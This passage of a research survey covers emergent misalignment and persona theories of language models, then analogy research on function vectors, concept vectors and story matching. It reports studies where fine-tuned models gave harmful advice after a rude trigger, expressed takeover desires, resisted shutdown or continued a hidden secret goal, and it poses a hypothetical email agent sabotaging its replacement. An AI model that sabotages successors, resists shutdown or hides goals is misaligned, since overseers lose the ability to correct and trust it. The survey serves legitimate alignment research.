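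Prompting with bird names had essentially no effect, even with as many as 90 examples, and neither did prompting with German cities or Israeli dishes. Berczi and colleagues conclude that prompting works only with a coherent persona that is well represented in pretraining. But fine-tuning on bird names did have an effect, which fits poorly with their suggestion that both methods update the same underlying belief. A defender could reply that prompts favor the narrow reading because text often continues a list in the style of its earlier entries.

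That reply may be right, but unless someone measures the priors independently, anyone who already knows the result can choose values that produce it. Betley and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation came after the fact. They have no general theory for predicting how a narrow dataset will generalize, and they think it may be difficult to find one.

### The character behind the answers

In emergent misalignment, the surprising training answers are harmful instead of archaic. Researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests, and the models then expressed desires to harm humans or take over the world. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation for both this result and the bird names. It proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training selects and refines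 one of them, the Assistant. Each training example should then make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that prompt. Someone who inserts vulnerabilities into a stranger's code is more likely than most people to wish others harm.

*Inoculation prompting* provides the clearest evidence that the implied character matters. Researchers keep the insecure code in the training data but rewrite the user's request to ask for it explicitly, and the resulting model does not become broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act and not to bully. Another possible explanation, which is less psychological, is that the model learns to write insecure code when a prompt asks for it and otherwise behaves as before. Betley and colleagues point out that developers can use the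 method only if they already know which generalization they want to prevent.

Marks and colleagues also discuss behavior that seems wrong for any human-like character. AI assistants have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, confirmed it in its reasoning, denied it in its answer and then confirmed it again. Strings of near-gibberish can make some models comply with harmful requests. The proposed explanation is that the model is still simulating the Assistant, but badly, like an actor with inconsistent stage directions. This is plausible for the arithmetic errors, but if it is used as a general defense, the theory rules out less, because poor simulation could explain almost any behavior that does not suit the character.

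A coin-flip experiment is harder to explain as poor simulation. The prompt was a user's message about flipping a coin to choose between two tasks, one that Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers and a harmful one that it strongly disprefers. The message broke off just before the result. When the model continued the user's text, the coin landed on the preferred task 88% of the time and on the harmful one 1% of the time. Across many variants, the pretrained version of the model usually gave both outcomes about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences had therefore influenced text that was supposed to be the user's. Marks and colleagues consider several explanations, including leakage of the Assistant's traits into other characters, and remain unsure how much of an AI assistant's behavior the Assistant persona explains.

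*Story Imprinting* (2026) also complicates the theory. It fine-tuned models on short stories in which one human gives another advice. In one dataset, 100 of the 6,000 stories featured a helpful character who starts giving subtly harmful advice after an insult. GPT-4.1 then gave harmful advice in 16% of ordinary chats where the user became rude, and in none where the user stayed polite. When all the stories were benign, the rate with rude users was 0.9%.

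The same researchers tested which characters have the most influence. They mixed stories about helpful people with stories about dismissive people and gave each group a different odd habit. For example, on hearing "don't", the helpful characters started talking about bees and the dismissive ones about crows. The model Kimi-K2.6 showed the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%, averaged over versions with the habits swapped. A system prompt that made the model dismissive reversed the pattern. In preliminary experiments, stories about AI characters did not have significantly more influence than stories about humans.

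These stories don't directly describe the Assistant, and no well-known type of character responds to "don't" with facts about bees, so it is hard to say that fine-tuning selected an existing persona. The researchers suggest instead that the model matches patterns in its internal states. If its state after an insult in a chat is similar enough to its state after an insult in a story, the model gives the same response.

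Others doubt that personas are the right explanation. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that emergent misalignment depends on the particular data and that researchers can predict it from the base model's representations. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect more brittle than earlier work implied and highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. Some apparent changes of character may reflect quirks of the dataset or the evaluation.

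### Is a persona a source?

The 19th century is barely a source in the structure-mapping sense. When the model answers "38", it carries over a fact that was true in 1880, which resembles a candidate inference. But the United States corresponds to itself, so the model doesn't need to match different objects by the relations among them. The century works more like a frame that determines which facts the model treats as current.

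The malicious persona in emergent misalignment is even vaguer. Marks and colleagues note that wrong answers to medical questions could come from a malicious Assistant or a sarcastic one. The two would behave differently in the email agent's position, and neither implies a particular story about being replaced or switched off.

The Terminator is a better candidate. The model corresponds to the robot, the date in the prompt corresponds to the date in the film, and the malevolent goals follow from the film rather than the training data. The date also suggests a specific remembered case, since 1984 has no special importance in a general idea of dangerous robots. Marks and colleagues describe a similar clue. When they began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model continued that the goal was "making paperclips", a stock example from discussions of AI takeover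 that its later training probably didn't reward.

Even so, neither result shows that the model mapped the film onto the conversation. It might only associate 1984 and the Terminator with killing. Reversing the roles in the prompt would help distinguish these explanations, for example by making the user the robot and the model the person the robot has come to find. If the model did map the film onto the conversation, it should predict that the user will be malevolent.

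The sabotage stories share the most structure with their target. The adviser corresponds to the Assistant and the advice seeker to the user, and in both cases an insult from the person seeking advice leads to harmful advice. But shared roles may matter less than shared manner. *Story Imprinting* compared helpful advisers with equally polite characters who were seeking help, and the model showed the advisers' habit in about 30% of conversations and the help-seekers' habit in about 20%. That gap is much smaller than the one between helpful and dismissive characters. In Gentner's terms, politeness is an attribute and advising someone is a relation, so the result looks more like matching mostly on attributes, as people often do in recall, than like structural alignment.

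For the email agent, the previous section assumed that surface likeness would favor texts about computers. If the affinity effect also holds for pretraining texts, texts about a courteous office worker might influence the agent more than texts about a hostile machine, even though the agent and the machine are both computers.

### What a known source adds to a forecast

A forecaster might not mind whether a persona counts as a source, as long as it helps to predict behavior. If the model could read a situation in several ways, the probability of a given behavior is a weighted average:

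P(behavior) = Σ P(reading) × P(behavior, given the reading)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the email agent has a 70% chance of reading the IT manager's note as a handover, 20% as a film and 10% as a test, and that its chance of sabotaging the newer system under those readings is 1%, 60% and 10% respectively. The overall forecast is then about 14%. Knowing the reading for certain would change the forecast to 1%, 60% or 10%. A real detector would make mistakes, but if it reported "film" for 80% of film readings and 10% of the others, a report of "film" would still raise the forecast to about 41%.

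Knowing the source adds nothing if every reading leads to the same behavior. An agent might answer urgent mail whether it takes its situation to be an office, a film or a test. Knowing the source adds little if it can be mapped onto the new situation in more than one way, as World War II could be onto the Gulf War. It also adds nothing if a researcher inferred the source from the same behavior it is supposed to predict. Someone who concludes that the bird-trained model has a 19th-century persona because it answered "38" has not predicted that answer. The persona is useful only if it correctly predicts answers to other questions, for example about medicine or transport.

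Simpler methods can forecast some behavior without identifying a source. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic advice about one subject and measured the same behavior on others. The two rates followed an approximate line:

Φ⁻¹(rate on the new subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. With invented values of −0.5 for α and 0.5 for β, a model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions would give them to about 31% of home-repair questions. If the medical rate were 84%, the forecast for home repair would be 50%.

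Mukherjee and colleagues tested such lines on models not used to fit them. The median R², the share of variation that the line explained, was 0.94 for sycophancy but only 0.67 for unsafe advice. The line also depended on which layers were fine-tuned. For a given rate of unsafe advice on the training subject, fine-tuning only the last three layers usually spread it less than fine-tuning only the first three. The method requires earlier measurements of the same behavior on the same pair of subjects, so it can't forecast effects that nobody would have thought to measure, such as a change in the number of US states a model reports after training on bird names.

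How far a trained behavior spreads to other prompts may also be predictable. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 120 models to show one of four behaviors, such as sycophancy or constant mentions of goblins, under one of 15 system prompts. Before each run, they measured how far the model's average activations under that prompt were from its average activations under the default prompt. The greater the distance, the more the behavior stayed confined to the training prompt, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. The distance helps predict the spread, but researchers have to know in advance which behavior to look for.

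Knowing which source a model reasons from could help most in predicting what kind of misbehavior it will show. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can differ markedly in which behaviors changed. If a model reasons from a film about a rebellious machine, the plot suggests particular actions, such as locking the doors, that can't be predicted from an overall rate.

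An alternative that takes little compute is to put some of the training examples in a prompt and see what the model does. Graham and colleagues found that this matched the direction of the political shift but understated its size, and did not produce the extreme answers that appeared after fine-tuning. Berczi and colleagues' results suggest that it would have given no warning for the bird names.

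People who read the training data also find its effects hard to predict. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built datasets that look like ordinary training data but change a model's behavior in unrelated ways. One of them, a set of everyday questions and answers, made a model apologize repeatedly when criticized. The team showed 64 such datasets to machine-learning researchers and asked which of eight behaviors each would cause. The 21 participants who passed an attention check were right 63% of the time. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because many datasets caused several behaviors. The best result reported for an AI model was 86%, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

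Much of GPT-5.6 Sol's advantage came from answering "resisting shutdown." 67% of the datasets made the fine-tuned model more likely to resist shutdown, and GPT-5.6 Sol usually chose that behavior when it missed the one that Ye and colleagues had designed the dataset to cause. It named the designed behavior in 57% of trials, compared with 21% for the participants and 12.5% for chance, so the data contained clues that most of the participants missed. But always answering "resisting shutdown," without reading the data, would have slightly outscored the human experts. A forecast based on a detected source would have to beat that kind of fixed guess as well as chance.

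## How models represent a relation apart from the things it relates

To map its situation onto a staff handover, the email agent needs a representation of "replaces" that applies both when a new program replaces an old one and when a new employee replaces a departing one. Researchers have mostly looked for such representations using simpler relations, such as "capital of" and "opposite of", which have clear right answers.

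### The parallelogram

In 1973, Rumelhart and Abrahamson proposed that concepts are points in a mental space and that a relation is the step from one point to another. To complete "A is to B as C is to D", a reasoner takes the step from A to B and repeats it from C:

D ≈ B − A + C

The four points then form a parallelogram. Forty years later, the idea seemed to work in *word embeddings*, lists of numbers that a program learns for each word from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. For example, the result of king − man + woman was close to queen.

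Researchers who score this arithmetic normally exclude the three input words as answers. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, observed that without this rule the nearest word is usually one of the inputs, most often C. With the rule, the method can find the right word even if the step doesn't capture the relation. For example, "debug" and "debugging" lie close together, so adding the short step between them to "scream" gives a point near "scream". The nearest remaining word is likely to be "screaming" whichever way the step points.

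*Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) traces the central problem to the steps themselves, which differ too much between pairs with the same relation to lead reliably from C to the right answer. Studies reviewed in *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) found that accuracy also falls as the related words become less similar. *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (2017) compared the parallelogram with human judgments on more than 5,000 comparisons between word pairs and found that it fitted some of the ten types of relation but not others. People's judgments of how alike two pairs are can also depend on the order of comparison, which a simple distance between points can't reproduce.

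Some relations can't form a parallelogram at all. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, give the example of opposites. If adding a vector *v* to "big" gives "small", then adding it to "small" should give "big":

big + *v* = small
small + *v* = big

Together these equations require *v* to be zero, so "big" and "small" would have to be the same point.

Part of the difficulty in a language model is that each activation carries a lot of other information. The activation for "boat" may encode that the word means a vehicle, begins with *b* and rhymes with "coat". Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, isolated the meaning using attention heads that copy an earlier word's meaning rather than its exact form. They combined the weights of 80 such heads into one matrix and multiplied activations from Llama-2-7B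 by it. For problems like Athens − Greece + China = Beijing, this raised accuracy from 47% to 80%. The candidate answers came only from the words in the task's dataset, but they included the three input words, so the result doesn't depend on the exclusion rule that Linzen criticized.

A word can also take part in many relations at once. For example, the Space Needle is in Seattle and is an observatory. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) suggests that a model may encode these facts in separate subspaces, or groups of directions, and that an example pairing the Space Needle with Seattle would strengthen the location subspace.

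A recent Princeton study, *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (Liu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026), partly restores support for that theory. The researchers gave six language models 846 word analogies that people had completed in an earlier study. Human raters then judged how well the answers preserved the relation, on a scale from 1 to 7. Five of the models scored an average of 0.08 to 0.18 points higher than people. The advantage came from people's less common answers and largely disappeared when the comparison covered only the most frequent answer to each problem.

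Liu and colleagues measured how well each answer completed a parallelogram in GloVe, an older set of word embeddings. The better the models' answers did this compared with people's, the larger the models' advantage in the ratings. Similarity to C did not explain this advantage, but it was slightly better than the parallelogram at predicting which answers people and models gave. When the researchers ranked about 2.2 million words by similarity to C, the top 0.1% contained 89% of the models' answers, compared with 86% when they ranked the words by the parallelogram.

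The parallelogram could therefore describe good answers without describing how a model finds them. In support of this, Liu and colleagues found that parallelograms in the activations of four of the models predicted the ratings much worse than parallelograms in GloVe did. But they used whole activations, and Feucht and colleagues' results suggest that whole activations can hide a structure that is clearer in a smaller subspace.

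The answers also show that a pair of words does not determine which relation is meant. Given "diary is to person as biography is to", people answered "author" and the models answered "subject". Both answers fit, because the person who writes a diary is also its subject.

### Function vectors

A model might represent a relation more like an instruction, such as "give the opposite", than like a step between two words. Todd and colleagues looked for such instructions in *in-context learning*, in which a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. For example, after "hot: cold, big: small, clean:", a model will probably write "dirty", although the prompt doesn't mention opposites.

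They first ran a model on many prompts like this one and averaged the output of each attention head at the last token. Then they shuffled the answers in the examples, so that "hot" might come with "small" and "big" with "cold". This made the model less likely to answer correctly. Finally, they ran the shuffled prompts again while replacing one head's output with its average from the intact prompts. The resulting change is the head's *causal indirect effect* (CIE):

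CIE(head) = P(right answer | shuffled prompt, head's output replaced) − P(right answer | shuffled prompt)

If the replacement raised the probability of "dirty" from 5% to 20%, for example, the head's effect on that prompt would be 0.15. Todd and colleagues averaged this number over prompts and tasks and selected the heads with the highest averages. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they kept 10 of the 448 heads. The *function vector* for a task is the sum of what these heads typically output during it:

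function vector = average output of head 1 + average output of head 2 + … + average output of head 10

Each head normally adds its output to the activation, so researchers can add the function vector to an activation in another prompt and see whether the model performs the task there. Across six tasks, including opposites, capital cities and translation into French, GPT-J answered 5.5% of questions correctly when the prompt contained no examples. Adding the function vector raised this to 57.5%. In Llama 2 70B, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions that the model could answer when given ten examples.

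The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J completed "When I think of the word *x*, it usually means" with the opposite of *x* 0.3% of the time without the function vector for opposites and 67.7% of the time with it.

One constant vector can produce opposites in both directions because later layers, not the vector itself, turn the word into its opposite, and what they compute depends on the word. Adding the vector near the end of the network, where few layers remain, had almost no effect. Todd and colleagues also built vectors that most strongly promoted the same 100 words as the original. For opposites, such a vector gave 4.8% accuracy, compared with 48.2% for the original, so making likely answers more likely wasn't enough.

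The parallelogram reappears among the function vectors themselves. Todd and colleagues tried to build a vector for "name the capital of the last country in this list" from three simpler ones:

last capital ≈ last country + first capital − first country

The composed vector gave 60% accuracy, compared with 32% for GPT-J given ten examples of the full task. The same method failed for translating the last word into French, with 6% accuracy compared with 45%.

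### Concept vectors

Researchers often treated function vectors as representations of the relation itself because the vectors worked in such varied prompts, but there were early signs that they held more than the relation. For instance, the vector for translating single words into French sometimes made GPT-J translate the whole sentence.

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested this with seven relations: opposite, category, cause and effect, synonym, translation, past tense and plural. They presented each relation in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English. They ran 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format, 1,050 in total, on two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

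They compared function vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Function vectors for the same relation were almost at right angles when one came from open questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors for different relations had an average similarity of 0.90 when they came from the same type of format.

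To find heads that track the relation regardless of format, the researchers used *representational similarity analysis* (RSA), a technique from neuroscience. For each head, they calculated the similarity between its outputs on every pair of prompts. They then checked whether the pairs with the same relation were the most similar ones, using Spearman's rank correlation. A small example with invented similarities shows how two heads might score:

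| Pair of prompts | Same relation? | Head that tracks relations | Head that tracks formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite, open / opposite, multiple-choice | Yes | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Category, open / category, multiple-choice | Yes | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Opposite, open / category, open | No | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Opposite, multiple-choice / category, multiple-choice | No | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| Opposite, open / category, multiple-choice | No | 0.20 | 0.10 |
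| Opposite, multiple-choice / category, open | No | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| **Rank correlation** | | **0.83** | **0** |

The full analysis covered more than 550,000 pairs for each head. A *concept vector* is the sum of the outputs of the heads with the highest RSA scores. It differs from a function vector only in how the heads are chosen.

In all four models, none of the five heads with the highest RSA scores was among the five with the largest causal effects. Among the top 20 heads by each measure, the overlap ranged from none in Llama 3.1 70B to four in Qwen 2.5 7B. Both kinds of head were at similar depths in the network.

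One possible explanation was that patching within a single format favors heads tied to that format. To test this, Opiełka and colleagues copied head outputs from one format into shuffled prompts in another. Patching across formats still identified function-vector heads, but none of the top five concept-vector heads.

The two kinds of vector also steer differently. The researchers mixed two tasks in one prompt, giving three examples of opposites and two of translation into French, and ended with a new word. When the word was "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave a 49% probability to "sa", the beginning of the French translation, and 2% to "sweet". They then added vectors for "opposite" taken from each of the three formats:

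| Format the vector came from | Largest gains with the function vector | Largest gain with the concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open questions in French | "su", +31 points, and "dou", +27 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple-choice questions | An opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

"Su" and "dou" are the beginnings of French words for "sweet", and answers in the multiple-choice examples started with the bracket. The function vectors carried over the language and layout of the prompts they came from. The concept vectors favored the English opposite every time. When the mixed prompt was in Spanish, concept vectors from English prompts steered the model toward the Spanish opposite, so they weren't just promoting English words.

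### Recognizing a relation and acting on it

Concept vectors are much weaker when the relation isn't already in the prompt. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) had earlier tried, in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, to make Llama 3.1 70B produce opposites without any examples. Function vectors succeeded 58% of the time and concept vectors 2%. Concept vectors seem able to strengthen a task only if the prompt already suggests it.

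In the same study, concept vectors also sometimes represented the correct relation on questions that the model then answered incorrectly. The researchers compare this to knowing an exam answer but not how to fill in the form.

Concept-vector heads do contribute something, at least when a model completes patterns. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) removed heads from 17 models that were completing patterns such as "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat", where the next word is "risk". Removing the heads with the highest concept scores lowered accuracy by up to 20.7 points more than removing the same number of random heads. For the heads with the largest patching effects, the figure was 42.6 points, reached with fewer removals. Both peaks came after removing between an eighth and a fifth of all the heads in a model, which is a crude intervention,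 and completing these patterns is a different kind of task from working with word relations.

The relationship between the two sets of heads is still unclear. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that concept-vector heads might detect the task while function-vector heads carry it out, or that concept-vector heads might be a backup the model rarely needs. The same task may also have several function vectors. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extended the extraction method from examples to other kinds of task prompt, and Opiełka and colleagues cite it as evidence that different ways of prompting produce different causal representations of a task.

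The representation that best identifies a relation may not be the one that determines the answer. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the email agent is acting on the relation "replaces", and collects examples from novels, personnel manuals and server logs. RSA would select heads that respond to replacement in all three, which would make a good detector, but the agent might use other heads to choose its next action. Patching would find heads that affect the output, but a vector extracted from novels might be very different from the one the agent uses when it reads email. The researcher would need a detector that works across formats, and then a causal test in the format the agent works in.

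### "Previous" and "next"

RSA doesn't find an invariant vector for every relation. In their 2025 paper, Opiełka and colleagues also tested "previous" and "next" on the Llama 3.1 models. Some prompts used familiar lists, such as Monday followed by Tuesday. Others showed a row of dots, a star, and letters or words, and the model had to name the nearest letter or word before or after the star.

No head had an RSA score above 0.16 for these relations, whereas the best score for relations such as "opposite" was 0.75. Yet Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 98% of the questions about familiar lists and 62% of those about the rows. It seems to have solved each kind of task differently, without a general representation of "next".

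This may explain why the model generalized badly to letter-string puzzles like those Copycat solves. With the alphabet in its normal order, it answered 35% of them correctly. Accuracy fell to 10% when the prompt gave a slightly reordered alphabet, and to zero for the most heavily shuffled alphabets. There were only 20 puzzles for each alphabet, so these figures are rough.

RSA can only find representations that show up in the angles between vectors, so it would miss "next" if a model encoded it in a more complicated way. Still, the result is a reason not to treat good performance as evidence of an abstract relation. A language model that can recite the days of the week may lack a general concept of "successor" like the one built into Copycat. Replacement also involves one thing coming after another, but these experiments did not test it.

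### Why word analogies fail

A word analogy gives the model one example of a relation to apply to something new, whereas in-context learning usually gives several. Besides the story task described earlier, Lee and colleagues studied analogies such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to", where the answer is George Orwell. They tested Llama-2-13B, Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-14B to find where the reasoning fails.

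A model might fail an analogy because it can't name the author of *1984*, or solve it because "George Orwell" often follows "*1984*". Lee and colleagues used two filters to exclude these cases. They first prompted the model for each fact directly, as in "The author of *1984* is", and kept only analogies whose facts it completed correctly. They then removed either "Jane Austen" or the whole first pair from the prompt, and dropped the analogy if the model still answered "George Orwell". For each model, they sampled 500 of the remaining analogies that it had solved and 500 that it had not.

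The filters don't rule out one shortcut. The model can infer from "Jane Austen" that the answer is a person, and Orwell may be the person it associates most strongly with *1984*. A stricter test would change the relation but keep the type of answer. "*Psycho* is to Alfred Hitchcock as *Jaws* is to" calls for Steven Spielberg, the director, while "*Psycho* is to Bernard Herrmann as *Jaws* is to" calls for John Williams, the composer. A model that only looked for a well-known person connected with *Jaws* would give the same answer to both.

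To find out which words mattered, Lee and colleagues used *attention knockout*, which stops the last token from taking in information from a chosen earlier position across a band of layers. Blocking *Persuasion* made little difference, but blocking "Jane Austen" or *1984* in the middle and upper layers had a large effect. This suggests that by those layers the position of "Jane Austen" already holds what the model needs from the first pair. In the failed analogies, blocking the word "as" also changed many answers, mostly in the early and middle layers.

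Lee and colleagues then used Patchscopes to read what these positions contained. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method, which gets the model to describe its own activations. Researchers copy an activation from the original prompt into a placeholder in a second prompt, written to draw out a description. For example, the second prompt might list several names, each followed by a short description, and end with the placeholder. The model then continues the text as if the placeholder were the next name. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues did this with the last token of "Alexander the Great", activations from the earliest layers produced text about Great Britain, slightly later ones about the Great Depression, and even later ones about Alexander.

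Unlike a probe, Patchscopes doesn't need a fixed list of categories, so it is useful for finding a source that nobody has named. But the model keeps computing after the researcher inserts the activation. Ghandeharioun and colleagues note that this can add information, so a correct description does not prove that the activation contained everything in the description.

To test whether a model represented a relation, Lee and colleagues wrote a prompt with labeled examples, such as "Japan is to Tokyo: capital of", and ended it with "*Persuasion* is to" and a placeholder. At the placeholder, they inserted the activation for "Jane Austen" from the analogy, and they counted the relation as present if the model wrote "author of". They could often read the relation from the middle and upper layers when the model had solved the analogy, but much less often when it had failed. Facts about the entities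 themselves, such as who Jane Austen was, could be read about equally well in both cases.

The second prompt names *Persuasion*, so a model could work out "author of" from the title and an activation that encodes only "Jane Austen". The researchers' prompt for reading the *1984* activation named George Orwell, which creates the same problem. This can't easily explain the difference between successes and failures, though, since the prompts revealed just as much in both groups and the models knew the facts in both. The failures might have involved relations that are harder to put into words.

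Lee and colleagues ran two repair experiments to test whether the failures came from extracting the relation or from applying it. In the first, they replaced the first pair of a failed analogy with a pair from an analogy the model had solved, keeping the relation the same. In the second, for the analogies that still failed, they copied the activation at the second entity ("Jane Austen" in the example) into the position of "as", to help the relation reach the rest of the prompt.

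| Model | Failures fixed by a new first pair | Remaining failures fixed by patching "as" | Fixed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 32.3% | 25.9% | 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 35.6% | 30.5% | 55.3% |
| Gemma-7B | 38.4% | 38.1% | 61.9% |

The first repair didn't change the relation, yet in about a third of the failures, it mattered which pair the model saw. If a model represented "author of" entirely apart from particular books and writers, any familiar book and its author should have conveyed the relation equally well. This experiment covered only three relations, "author of", "composer of" and "official language of", so the proportion could be different for others.

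The second repair suggests that some models had extracted the relation but not passed it on. Lee and colleagues contrast this with people, who mainly struggle to find a relation and can usually apply it once they have it. For example, most of Gick and Holyoak's students solved the tumor puzzle once they knew a story might help.

The figures for the second repair are probably too high. Lee and colleagues tried copying from each layer to each layer and reported the combination that worked best, which favors combinations that did well partly by luck. Besides the relation, the copied activation contains information about Jane Austen, which could have helped by making it clearer that the answer should be a writer. Copying a writer's activation from a prompt without an analogy would help to separate these explanations. If that fixed as many answers, the model would have been missing information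 about what kind of thing to name, not about its relation to *1984*.

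## How models line up two situations given in the prompt

A situation has several relations to carry over, while a word analogy has only one. The same person or object often takes part in more than one of a situation's relations, so a reasoner has to match the parts consistently. Researchers usually test this by giving the model a source story and two or more others, then asking it to pick the one most analogous to the source.

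A widely used set of 18 such problems comes from a 1993 study by Gentner and two colleagues. In one source story, a principal raises his own salary but has no money for the teachers, and an angry teacher sets fire to his office. The model then chooses between two stories about a ship in which the captain plans a vacation while everyone else stays on board, and a sailor attacks the captain's cabin with dynamite. The sailor acts in revenge in the right answer, while in the wrong one the sailor acts out of impatience before the captain has announced anything, and the others have to stay to repair the ship. The two ship stories have the same characters and most of the same events, and differ mainly in what causes what.

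### Structure or surface?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu used these problems in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), which argued that language models had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy without being trained for it. On the stories, GPT-4 chose correctly 75% of the time and people about 85%. But GPT-4 got 16 of the 18 problems right when the correct answer came first and only 11 when it came second.

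Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, repeated the test and found the same bias. GPT-4 scored 100% when the right answer came first and 72% when it came second, while people scored 78% either way. They also noticed that the right answers often follow the source story sentence by sentence. In one source story, a mule suspects that some pears are rotten and decides to get some to find out. At the same point in the right answer, a girl suspects that some records are bad and decides to buy them to find out. A solver could match these sentences without working out why the characters acted as they did. When Lewis and Mitchell paraphrased the right answers to remove such parallels, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86% to 72% and people's from 78% to 70%. With only 18 stories, they could not tell whether GPT-4's larger drop was more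 than chance.

The two groups also disagreed about letter-string puzzles with reordered alphabets, on which models did badly. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) defended their original conclusion in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They attributed the failures partly to poor counting, because a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code solved many of the puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell replied that the puzzles require only understanding "next" and "previous", not knowing each letter's position.

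Later models caught up with people on the stories. *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (Inani, Kabra and colleagues, 2025) reports 85.4% accuracy for Llama 3.1 70B and 84.7% for people. The paper also tests a much simpler method, which uses BERT, an older language model, to turn each story into a single vector and then picks the answer whose vector is closer to the source story's. This method was right on 78% of the problems without matching any parts of the stories, so high accuracy on them is weak evidence of structural alignment.

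New puzzles reduce the risk that a model has already seen the answers. In *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024) paired words with symbols. For example, "square" goes with C C C, "rectangle" with c c c and "circle" with C C, and the solver has to complete "oval". The best models matched people's accuracy in several conditions, but the order of the lines and the presence of an irrelevant line, such as "pillow" paired with A P, affected models more than people. Musker and colleagues concluded that models may show one way analogy could work, but probably not how it works in people.

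Results in 2026 still depend heavily on the model and the stories. Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives*, tested two models with 8 billion parameters on pairs of stories. When Qwen3-8B reasoned step by step, it chose correctly 79% of the time if the right answer resembled the source story on the surface and 42% if it didn't, compared with 50% for guessing. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) reviews results from an earlier benchmark, *AnaloBench* (2024), whose stories run from one sentence to 30. Larger models did better, but as the stories got longer, their advantage shrank and accuracy fell much more for models than for people.

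Evidence from inside the models also suggests that they can use structure. *Emergent symbolic mechanisms support abstract reasoning* (2025) describes attention heads that turn words into abstract variables based on the relations among the words. For example, in "hat, risk, hat" such heads would give the first and third words the same variable. Heads in later layers predict the next variable in the pattern, and heads in the last layers retrieve the word that belongs to it. Matching two stories takes more than this, because corresponding parts are usually different words with different meanings.

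### The Mutual Alignment Score

Lee and colleagues looked for a mapping between stories in the models' activations. Their *Mutual Alignment Score* compares a source story with one candidate story, separately at each layer:

1. Take the activation of every token in both stories and scale each one to length 1.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity between every source token and every candidate token.
3. For each source token, find the most similar candidate token, then find the source token most similar to that candidate token. If this leads back to the starting token, the pair is a *mutual best match*.
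4. Divide the number of mutual best matches by the number of tokens in the shorter story.

Suppose the email agent's prompt did include a story about a staff handover. The table gives invented similarities for three words from the handover (the rows) and three from the agent's situation (the columns), with each word treated as one token:

| | agent | replacement | mailbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| **employee** | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
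| **successor** | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| **keys** | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

"Employee" and "agent" are each other's best match. So are "keys" and "mailbox", even though their similarity is only 0.45, because neither has a better partner. "Successor" has no mutual match because it is most similar to "agent", which is closer to "employee". Two of the three pairs match, so the score is 2/3, or about 0.67. If the similarity between "successor" and "replacement" were 0.60 instead of 0.50, all three pairs would match and the score would be 1.

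Apart from ties, a token can belong to only one mutual best match, so the score respects one-to-one matching. It does not check parallel connectivity, the requirement that matching relations have matching participants. If "employee" matched "replacement" and "successor" matched "agent", the score could still be 1, even though this mapping would give the email agent the successor's role. Relations affect the score only indirectly. For example, the activation for "successor" might encode that this person is taking over someone's job, making it more similar to the activation for "replacement". The score also weights every token equally, so two matching commas count as much as two matching characters.

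### Alignment in 360 story questions

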